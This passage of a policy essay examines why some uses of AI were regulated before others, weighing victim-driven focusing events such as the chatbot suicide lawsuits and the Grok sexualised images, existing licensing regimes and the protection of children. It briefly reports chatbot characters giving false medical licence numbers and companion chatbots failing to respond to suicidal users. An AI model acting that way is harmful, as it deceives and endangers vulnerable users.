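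The second test concerns AI directly. In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office was randomly assigned an email with a story about AI, expert information and a fact sheet, or, as a control, only a description of the think tank. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, and they treat the two as equally effective.

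These are relative increases. If 5 offices in 100 had responded to the control email, fewer than 7 in 100 would have responded to a story. Clicking on a link is also a much smaller commitment than sponsoring a bill.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories used in the experiment. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police arrested after face recognition software wrongly matched his picture. Legislators responded about equally to emails about ethical harm and economic competition. The experiment supports the claim that stories get attention, but it does not show that a story needs a victim.

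A third body of evidence comes from psychology. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) started from the widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save the same number of people known only as a statistic. One proposed cause is that people respond to the proportion of a group that is at risk. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten in a country of millions, and a single known victim can be seen as a group of one, all of which is at risk.

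The best-known experiment is by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Half the letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, and half had a picture and short description of one little girl. People gave $1.17 on average after reading the facts and $2.83 after reading about the girl. Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.26 for the facts and $1.36 for the girl, so the lesson reduced donations for the girl and barely raised donations for the facts.

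Later research gives this finding little support. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, so showing a particular victim accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how people responded. The largest experiments found almost no effect, and one with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data, allowed for journals' preference for positive results, and got an average of 0.002. They also tried to repeat the experiment with the little girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with an effect size of 0.000 compared with 0.06 in the original. Another team repeated a related experiment with 1,835 Americans and found that it made no difference whether the sick children had names and pictures,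 or whether there was one child or eight.

The usual psychological explanation for why named victims move people is weak, at least for small gifts from strangers. Legislatures may still respond to named victims for reasons that have little to do with sympathy, all of which appear in the chatbot cases. A named victim often has relatives who will testify at every hearing, and a lawyer whose complaint makes private records public. After a well-documented death, officials can't say they didn't know.

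### Two deaths and the chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. Very few people outside his family knew of any connection until 22 October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. According to Built In, the suit alleges that the companies neither notified her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In Birkland's terms, the lawsuit rather than the death was the focusing event, because that was when the public and officials learned of the case at the same time.

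Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's first chatbot bill, on 30 January 2025, a little over three months after the suit. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a press release from his office, gives Setzer's death as its first example of the danger. Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings. The state Senate passed the bill on 3 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots*. New York had by then enacted its own law in its May budget.

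Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. This second case arrived when the bill was well advanced, and its effect is easier to check:

- On 15 July, before the lawsuit, an Assembly committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1.
- On 20 August, the Assembly's spending committee put the bill in its suspense file, where it holds costly bills until it decides which ones may proceed. Many die there.
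- On 29 August, three days after the lawsuit, the committee released the bill by 13 votes to 1.
- On 4 September the Assembly amended it, on 10 September it passed it by 59 to 1, and on 11 September the Senate agreed by 33 to 3.
- The governor signed it on 13 October.

Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine in August. The letter may have helped the bill in the spending committee, where a bill can fail without a recorded argument. But the bill already had lopsided support in July, and Raine's case can't explain why it existed or most of its contents. Nor can the case explain New York's law, which passed three months before the public first heard of Raine.

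Setzer's case is a much more plausible trigger. The bill came after the lawsuit, its sponsor cited the death, and its main duties match what the family said had gone wrong. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds a suicide protocol in every state law it counts. Some laws go beyond the case. Georgia and Washington also cover eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats to other people.

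Raine's death had its clearest effect a year later, when California enacted a law named after him in September 2026. The law requires an operator whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm to alert the child's parents (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI, which his parents were suing, supported the law.

The Setzer case is the closest thing in AI to the antitoxin deaths of 1901, but an earlier, similar death did not have the same effect. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a married father had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so lawmakers could have added a rule in response, but they did not. The newspaper withheld the man's name and he was an adult, so the difference in outcome fits both the visible-victim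 view and the view that lawmakers put children first.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to have its chatbot, Grok, alter any picture posted there. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Few of the people in them became known by name. The scandal became visible because of the number of images and the company involved, and no single victim was at its centre.

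| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Ordered X to remove the images and report back within 72 hours | Existing rules for online platforms |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok for some weeks | Existing controls on internet content |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X | Online Safety Act 2023 |
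| 13 January | United States Senate | Passed a bill to let victims sue | New law, which still needed the House |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general opened an investigation of Grok's maker, xAI | Existing state law |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X | Digital Services Act 2022 |
| February | United Kingdom | Brought into force the crime of creating such images | Act passed in 2025 |
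| June to December | European Union | Approved and then applied a ban on AI systems that make such images | New provision of the AI Act |

Governments responded within days when they already had the power to act. X restricted the feature in mid-January, well before any new law could have applied. New prohibitions took much longer. The EU's ban took eleven months to come into force, and it was that quick because lawmakers attached it to the Digital Omnibus, which was already under negotiation for other reasons. The American drug amendments of 1962 had a similar history.

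In Britain the scandal mostly sped up decisions that ministers had already taken. A 2025 law had made it a crime to create these images, though the offence was not yet in force, and in December 2025, before the scandal, the government had promised to ban tools that undress people in photographs. The bill that the US Senate passed in January also predated the scandal. Senators had introduced it after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024, and the Senate had passed it that July, but the House let it lapse.

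The Grok scandal can't explain why sexual deepfakes were among the first uses of AI that lawmakers regulated, because New South Wales, Virginia and South Korea had acted years earlier. It probably does explain why the EU went beyond the people who share the images and banned the tools.

### Rules that came before any injury

Several uses of AI were regulated before they had any victims, which counts against the view that visible victims decide the order. Nevada made rules for self-driving cars seven years before a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the first such death. San Francisco banned police face recognition eight months before Detroit police arrested Williams. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, although no such model has caused the mass casualties that the laws describe. Gene splicing also got its first rules before anyone had been hurt.

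A defender can reply that a feared harm has the same effect as a real one if it is vivid enough. Birkland's definition of a focusing event allows for this, since it includes events that only reveal the possibility of worse harm. On this reading, the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a focusing event because it showed millions of people at once what AI could do. Levy also reports that New York's governor signed the October 2026 chatbot law amid growing warnings that AI could threaten human existence.

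This reply seriously weakens the view. Almost any well-publicised product launch or open letter could count as an event of this kind, so no early rule could be evidence against the view. To stay testable, it has to predict different outcomes for feared and actual harms. It might predict, for example, that fear leads to reporting duties and actual injury leads to prohibitions. The frontier laws fit, since they mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. So do the chatbot laws, which moved from disclosure to bans on particular behaviour as cases accumulated. San Francisco's outright ban doesn't fit, because no wrongful arrest was publicly known at the time.

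### Shocks that led to no rule

Raine's father and Garcia both testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Senators introduced a bill the next month to keep AI companions away from minors, but Congress had not passed a chatbot law by December 2026. State legislators and members of Congress had heard about the same deaths, in several cases from the same parents, and had similar public support. So the deaths can't explain why many states acted and Congress did not, and they can't explain Arizona's veto either.

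One could reply that a shock works only under certain conditions, such as a clear cause, an already drafted remedy, and an institution with the power to act. This is sensible and matches what Wilkinson and colleagues found. But if a shock produces a rule only where a draft or a regulator already exists, the order of regulation depends heavily on where those exist. The accident then explains why a law passed in one year rather than three years later.

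Companion chatbots are the best evidence that visible victims help decide what is regulated first. No American regulator was responsible for them, and the California bill came after the lawsuit. A visible victim does seem to have put the subject on the agenda as well as speeding up legislation. Even so, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) describes 2025 as the first year in which several states, including Utah and Maine, introduced or enacted chatbot bills. Utah's law concerns mental health chatbots, which had raised questions about unlicensed therapy before Setzer's case became public. Some chatbot laws would probably have appeared around then anyway, though perhaps not with a suicide protocol in nearly all of them.

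### Whether the public has to be ready

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the more basic objection that a disaster alarms people about AI only if it fits a danger they already have in mind. She therefore thinks some people who worry about AI are wrong to expect a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive, to bring regulation without much effort on their part.

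Elmore argues that deaths alone never produce regulation, and gives the example of an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. At first each hospital reports its own deaths and its own explanation, such as a power cut or a faulty software update. Lawyers and companies have reasons to prefer some of these explanations. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people already believe another one, and the rest are arguing about end-of-life care. The next such story causes less alarm because people have heard it before.

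The chatbot laws give this some support. By 2024 parents and legislators had spent a decade arguing about what social media does to teenagers, so when someone died after months of talking to an app, they understood it at once. The sexual deepfake laws also addressed a familiar kind of harm, since nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate pictures without consent.

Three Mile Island counts against Elmore's remedy, though. The American public was unusually well prepared for a nuclear accident, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about one, had opened twelve days earlier, but people were prepared to interpret an accident in opposite ways. A campaign that teaches half the public to see an AI accident as a warning may prompt the industry to teach the other half to see it as a fault that engineers can fix. Schiff and Schiff's results are also mild evidence against the remedy. Legislators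 in states that had not yet passed any AI law were more likely to respond to the emails than those in states with experience of the subject, so a lack of preparation did not stop them from paying attention.

The cases above suggest that a clear cause matters at least as much as a prepared public. In Elmore's hospital scenario, nobody knows for weeks what killed the patients. In the Setzer and Raine cases, the families had written records of the conversations and included them in their complaints.

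## The view that existing regulators and licences decide the order

When Sewell Setzer died, no American agency was responsible for companion chatbots. Driving, medicine, lending and therapy already had regulators, and most people and firms in these fields needed a licence. Defenders of the second view expect AI rules to come first in areas like these, because the law already defines the activity and an agency already has the staff to enforce it. Officials need only decide that the old rule covers the AI version, or ask the legislature for a short amendment. Lawmakers who start from nothing have to define the activity, choose who will enforce the rule, and outvote their opponents all at once.

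A permit requirement also changes who has to act first. A company can sell a new kind of companion app until lawmakers stop it, but it can't let software prescribe drugs until the government allows it. A company that needs permission therefore has to approach the government before it has many users. Google was testing self-driving cars when it lobbied for Nevada's 2011 law, which helps explain how that law could come before the industry.

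### The fixed cost of a rule

The economic version of this argument comes from Mulligan and Shleifer, in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (2005). Some costs of regulation stay the same however many people a rule covers, such as drafting a text, reaching agreement on it and setting up a bureau. In simplified form, their model has a government adopt a rule on a type of dispute when

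number of disputes × (political value of a rule per dispute − running cost per dispute) > fixed cost

The number of disputes in a state is its population multiplied by the rate of disputes per resident. Suppose a rule on AI therapy has a political value of $10 per dispute after running costs, and one resident in fifty has a dispute over AI therapy each year. The rule is then worth $2 million a year in a state of ten million people and $200,000 in a state of one million. If a new bureau costs $1 million a year, only the large state will regulate. If an existing licensing board can do the work for $100,000 a year, both will.

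Mulligan and Shleifer tested the effect of population by measuring the text of state statutes, in kilobytes, for 37 states. On average, a state with twice the population of another had about 24 per cent more law. Larger states also acted earlier. Across 37 occupations in 48 states, the ten largest states began licensing about five years before the ten smallest. A small state would need far longer than five years to grow into a large one, so the small states probably copied rules that large states had already paid to develop.

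Other explanations fit the same numbers. *Population predicts regulation* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports the same pattern in Australian states and Canadian provinces. It suggests that larger places may have more harms worth regulating, or that the people who lose from a rule may find it harder to organise there.

Mulligan and Shleifer's test of the prediction that matters most here, that existing administration makes the next rule cheaper, was weaker. Their example is France, where the Revolution created an administration that reached down to the villages, which made it fairly easy to add military conscription. They also compared countries with French-style and other civil law against countries with English-style law, and found more regulation in the civil law countries on every measure except the death penalty. But legal traditions differ in many ways besides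 the cost of administration. Population doesn't predict the first AI laws especially well. California, New York and Illinois passed several of them, but Nevada had fewer than three million people when it passed the first law on self-driving cars.

### Cars, medical software, insurance and banks

In the United States, states license drivers, and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how manufacturers build cars. Driving software is part of the car and also does the driver's job, so either the states or the federal government could have claimed authority over it.

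The states moved first, through the offices that issue driving licences. In May 2012 Nevada's motor vehicle department issued its first licence to test a self-driving car, a Toyota that Google had converted. California gave its motor vehicle department the same task that year.

California's permit system let the state respond quickly to an accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, without needing a vote by legislators. Some states instead used their authority to protect self-driving vehicles. Tennessee barred its cities from banning them, according to Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*.

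NHTSA has no such permit to withdraw. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and the agency investigates defects and orders recalls afterwards. Not all existing regulators issue licences, and those that don't issue them learn about new products much later.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a product before anyone uses it. Since 1976 it has regulated medical devices, which include software that the seller intends for diagnosing or treating disease. Depending on the risk, the maker must show either that the product is equivalent to one already on the market or that it is safe and effective. The FDA approved a neural network for rechecking cervical smears in 1995, long before any state had an AI law. In 2018 it authorised a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, the first device to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting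 the image. In a trial with 900 patients, the system correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with the disease and about 90 per cent of those without it. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries.

The FDA's power over a product depends on what the seller says it is for. An app sold for "wellness" is usually outside that power, even if users ask it about chest pain. In 2016 Congress also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice.

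Insurers need a licence in each state where they do business, and state insurance departments already inspect them and punish unfair discrimination. Many of these departments have adopted a model bulletin on AI. It is only guidance, but an insurer that ignores it can still break the older statutes it is based on. New laws also use this supervision. Taft lists a Maryland law that makes health insurers report how they use AI in denying claims and lets the state audit them, and a Nebraska law that requires reviewers of treatment requests to tell the state's insurance department if they use AI.

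Bank regulators have been slower to write binding rules. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator issued nonbinding guidance telling banks to have people who did not build a model check whether it works. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress ordered a binding rule on software that estimates what a house is worth for a mortgage. Although bank regulators were already in place, six federal agencies took until 2024 to finish the rule, and it took effect in October 2025.

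### Therapy

Therapy is the clearest case of a licence leading to a new AI law. Licensing laws bar unqualified people from practising, but a company could argue that a program isn't a person, or that it offers self-help rather than treatment. Illinois answered the first argument in August 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, whose purpose clause counts "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among unlicensed providers. The department that licenses therapists enforces the act.

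Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, mostly through their power to license professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Maine's law dates from April, and Colorado's, Vermont's and Rhode Island's date from June. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists these five plus Illinois and Nevada. But the fifth new state, Tennessee, forbids only AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska isn't on the list, although its 2026 chatbot law has a similar clause, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Six is therefore a better count of the states that ban therapy by AI itself.

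Colorado has tried two approaches whose costs can be compared. Its 2026 therapy law bars professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients unless the professional takes part in real time. The state also passed a broad law on automated decisions, then replaced it. The table shows what each bill was expected to cost the government, based on Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal notes *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The estimate for the replacement law dates from May 2026, before its final passage.

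| Colorado law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI, 2024 | Risk programmes, impact assessments, notices | Attorney general and district attorneys | No new money |
| Automated decisions, 2026 | Notices, explanations, human review | Attorney general | $56,286 and 0.4 of a post, for one year |
| AI in therapy, 2026 | No therapy by AI alone | Existing licensing boards, with the attorney general | $0 and no posts |

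Maine's staff likewise expected the licensing office to cover the cost of the state's therapy law from its existing budget, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These numbers support Mulligan and Shleifer only weakly, because the differences are tiny for a state government and the ambitious 2024 act needed no new money either. That act ran into difficulty because nobody agreed on what it covered. Colorado's courts thought it applied to any work that a computer completes without a person, and estimated that they would need $673,957 and 7.6 posts in the first year. The legislature's staff read the definition more narrowly. In April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act until the state had written rules and the court had ruled on a lawsuit by xAI. There was much less doubt about who counts as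 a therapist. An existing licence probably helps a legislature more by avoiding arguments over definitions than by saving money.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board used an existing law, without amendment, to sue the company behind Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on an act that lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was hurt, so the regulator can act before there is a visible victim. A key part of the case is that a chatbot character gave a false medical licence number. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other services also gave false numbers when reporters repeated the test.

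California and Oregon have extended rules on professional titles instead. Taft lists a California law that makes AI developers subject to the state's ban on falsely claiming a health care licence, and an Oregon law that bars AI from using titles such as "RN" (registered nurse). Such rules are easy to pass and to obey, because a chatbot can drop the title and keep giving the advice.

### Utah's prescriptions

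Licensing law can also allow a technology under certain conditions. Utah's legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can waive some rules for a limited trial, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* explains. On 6 January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle addictive medicines. In the first phase a clinician must approve every renewal, according to News From The States.

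In October Utah went further and let software from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two more pilots that began around the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor care plans.

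The state could set these conditions because prescribing without a licence is illegal. The company needed a waiver, which the state could grant in stages. A general chatbot that gives advice about acne creams needs no waiver, so nobody in Utah decides how many of its first answers a doctor should read. Georgia and Rhode Island have similarly opened another licensed activity by allowing AI to write prescriptions for glasses and contact lenses under certain conditions.

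In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a joint letter from the AI office and the division that issues professional licences. Officials said that practising doctors had reviewed the plan and that a clinician was still checking each renewal. They had received no reports of serious harm, though outside testers had found ways that someone might deliberately trick the system.

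The existing regulator in Utah was two bodies that disagreed about the pilot. The board of practitioners wanted to stop it, while the civil servants who run the licensing system wanted it to continue.

### Whether an existing regulator delays new laws

If officials can already act, legislators may see less need for a new statute. The obvious test is the case of Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software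 was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

Arizona's governor, who had welcomed the tests with few conditions, suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. They recommended that NHTSA make companies submit safety reports before testing on public roads. The agency kept those reports voluntary and in 2021 used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes.

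Congress already had a bill, as it had before many earlier disasters, but this one would mostly have loosened the rules. The House had passed it in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar version that October. The House version would eventually have let NHTSA exempt up to 100,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer from existing safety standards. Both versions would have stopped states from regulating how self-driving cars perform. Several Democratic senators were already holding up the Senate bill, and groups representing state governments objected to states losing their powers. A death made it harder to argue for looser rules, and the bill expired at the end of 2018. Congress had not passed a replacement by the end of 2025.

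Existing authority did get in the way of a federal statute here, because the state departments stood to lose powers and any national law meant a fight over who would be in charge. It did little to make a federal statute unnecessary. The bill might have failed even without those powers, since its opponents had other complaints, including that it would have let companies force injured passengers into private arbitration.

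Other domains fit the simpler version of the claim better. Congress has adjusted the FDA's powers over software several times without writing a separate law on medical AI. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions treats lenders as complying if they already follow federal notice rules, and exempts certain insurers that comply with state insurance law. The EU postponed its high-risk rules longest for AI in products such as medical devices, after manufacturers argued that older safety law already covered those products. According to Goodwin, a New York bill on AI in consumer lending was still waiting for the governor's signature in June 2026, 49 years after the federal standard for credit scoring took effect.

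Hiring may belong here too. A federal commission has enforced the law against job discrimination since 1965, and in 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines on selection tests that were broad enough to cover software. Legislators could therefore assume that an existing agency was already responsible for hiring tools.

If an early law shows that an existing regulator made legislation easy, and a late one shows that it made legislation unnecessary, then no date could count against the view. Its supporters have to choose one measure, either the first binding rule of any kind or the first new statute. The view explains first binding rules well, since officials applied old powers to credit scoring in 1977 and to cervical smears in 1995, decades before the state AI laws of 2019. It explains new statutes much less well. Companion chatbots and frontier models had no regulator or licence of their own,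 yet states legislated on both within about three years. The therapy laws came quickly because the old licences nearly covered the software but left room for doubt.

### Whom the licence protects

A sceptic will say that licensing laws protect the profession more than the public. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. Economists have since found fairly consistently that licensing raises the pay of licence holders, but much less evidence that it improves quality. Therapy is also scarce. More than 100 million Americans live in places the federal government classes as short of mental health workers, and some of them would be choosing between a chatbot and no therapy.

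The Illinois law gives the sceptic several pieces of evidence. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department, IDFPR, said the law would protect patients and also "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The department credited the state's social workers' association with helping to produce the law. The act lets therapists use AI for scheduling and notes, which saves them work, but bans it from providing the therapy that clients pay them for.

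Still, the public has an interest in knowing whether a therapist is qualified, and some people without a financial stake have taken the professions' side. Public Citizen (2026), which represents consumers, backed the Utah board's call to suspend the prescription pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors, asked for safeguards and physician oversight. The Colorado House Democrats reported that a sponsor of the state's therapy law pointed to lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots, so visible victims also played some part in that law.

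Motive affects what a rule contains more than when it arrives. Practitioners sit on medical and therapy boards, while civil servants run motor vehicle departments. Taxi and lorry drivers hold licences too, but they don't control the offices that issue them, which began letting driverless cars onto the road in 2012. Utah's licensing division let AI renew prescriptions while the doctors on its medical board tried to stop it. These few cases can't prove the pattern, but they suggest that licensing brings a technology under some rule early, and that whether the rule is a ban or a trial depends a good deal on who runs the licensing.

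## The view that harm to children and other vulnerable groups decides the order

Licensing can't explain why the heaviest duties in the chatbot laws protect users under 18, since nobody needs a licence to run an app that talks to teenagers. People who hold the third view say the reason is that children can't vote or hire a lobbyist, and almost everyone agrees that somebody should look after them. A legislator who opposes a child-safety bill may have to defend that vote at every later election, while a supporter seldom has to. Companies know this, so they usually praise a bill's purpose and dispute its details.

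Lawmakers may also ask for less proof when children are at risk. On a conference panel described in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, spoke of society's "very low tolerance for harm to children". Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said on the same panel that causation is hard to prove, and that it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to provide enough evidence to act on social media. American states regulated chatbots without waiting for evidence of that kind.

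If the view is right, the law should also protect children before adults within a single use of AI. That happened with sexual images, since federal law has covered altered pictures of identifiable children since 1996, 23 years before Virginia's law on deepfakes of adults. It also happened with face recognition in New York State, which suspended its use in schools in December 2020 but let the police keep using it.

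### Image and power

The political scientists Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argued that a policy depends on the power and popular image of the people it affects. Power here means their votes, wealth and how readily they organise. Their popular image may be unfair and can change. Combining power and image gives four types of group.

| | Seen as deserving | Seen as undeserving |
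|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Advantaged, such as business and veterans | Contenders, such as big unions and the rich |
| Weak | Dependents, such as children and disabled people | Deviants, such as criminals and drug addicts |

Schneider and Ingram expect politicians to help the advantaged and punish deviants more than the stated goals justify, because politicians gain most from doing so. Contenders get quiet favours, and burdens that look heavier than they are. Officials want to appear to support dependents but don't like spending money on people with little power. They therefore pass symbolic laws, leave the matter to lower levels of government, and forbid things "for her own good", a phrase Schneider and Ingram take from the reasons given for locking up runaway girls.

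Much of this fits AI. States have passed the chatbot laws, but Congress has not. Those laws limit what children may do with a chatbot and cost the public very little. Sexual-deepfake laws punish someone the public despises on behalf of someone it pities, so a politician gains support for both the punishment and the protection. The theory fits the companies less well, because it predicts that legislators will be reluctant to burden a rich and fairly popular industry. Explaining this by saying that the public now sees AI companies as undeserving would be adjusting the theory after seeing the result.

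In *Social Construction (Continued)*, an exchange with Ingram and Schneider, another political scientist, Robert Lieberman, called the theory circular because if policies help to create a group's image, the image can't simply explain the policies. Ingram and Schneider replied that they wanted to understand how images shape policies, which then shape how citizens see government and take part in it. The theory's measurement is also weak. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, reviewed 111 empirical applications of the theory from 1993 to 2013, but Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, pointed out that nobody had systematically checked whether people agree on which group is which type.

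Anyone who uses the theory to explain AI law faces the same problem. If "vulnerable" means whoever lawmakers protected early, no law could count against the view. "Under 18" is a safer criterion because anyone can check whether a group meets it without knowing when lawmakers protected that group.

### How legislators voted

If almost nobody votes against protecting children, the roll calls should show it. The table gives the final vote in each legislature's lower chamber, or in the European Parliament, counting only members who voted yes or no.

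| Bill | Subject | For and against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US, 2025 | Sexual images, real or AI-made | 409–2 | Over 99% |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Companion chatbots | 59–1 | 98% |
| SB 1119, California, 2026 | Children's use of chatbots | 64–4 | 94% |
| HB 1263, Colorado, 2026 | Chatbots | 42–22 | 66% |
| AI Act, EU, 2024 | Most uses of AI | 523–46 | 92% |
| SB 189, Colorado, 2026 | Automated decisions | 57–6 | 90% |
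| SB 205, Colorado, 2024 | High-risk AI | 41–22 | 65% |
| HB 2094, Virginia, 2025 | High-risk AI | 52–46 | 53% |

The extreme cases fit the view. Virginia's broad bill passed narrowly at every stage. VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025), a bill history from a Virginia nonprofit, records two House committee votes of 12 to 10 and a Senate vote of 21 to 19, which matched the chamber's party split. The governor vetoed the bill in March 2025.

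LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), a bill-tracking record, shows that the California Assembly voted 59 to 1 for SB 243, with 20 of its 80 members not voting. Some were surely just absent, but California legislators who dislike a popular bill often withhold their vote, which has the same effect as a no and is easier to explain to constituents. The margin therefore overstates enthusiasm for the bill, though it suggests that few members wanted to be seen opposing it.

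Colorado is an awkward case for this view because its chatbot bill first passed the House by only 40 to 24 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The bill's final margin was almost the same as that of the state's much-disputed 2024 act on high-risk AI (Colorado Legislative Council Staff). Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats in 2026, so the chatbot vote probably ran close to party lines. The bill still became law when the governor signed it on 29 May (BillTrack50, 2026).

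In the same session the House passed SB 189, a broad bill with no particular focus on children, by 57 to 6. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) explains that the bill passed easily because it replaced the 2024 act, which was due to take effect in June, with a weaker law that would take effect later. Even legislators who oppose regulation had a good reason to vote for it, so the lopsided vote may reflect how little the bill demands and doesn't show that broad rules are popular.

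Critics said the same of California's first chatbot law. According to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" that industry pressure had watered down. The governor vetoed the stricter bill that Steyer's group had sponsored, saying that its limits might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots (Newsday, 2025). This first law fits well with Schneider and Ingram's prediction that dependents receive symbolic policy. But the prediction fits badly with Adam's Law, which California enacted eleven months later. That law is far more demanding, and the Senate passed it with no votes against.

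Bills that would protect disadvantaged adults did worse than average before 2025. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, in *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, counted 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, of which legislatures approved 142, or 16 per cent. Legislatures approved 16 of the 138 bills against algorithmic discrimination and similar unfair treatment, or about 12 per cent. These bills may have struggled because they put duties on companies, whoever the victims were, since only 23 of 264 bills on private companies' use of AI passed, or 9 per cent. The categories overlap, so the comparison is rough.

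### What 1,331 incidents can show

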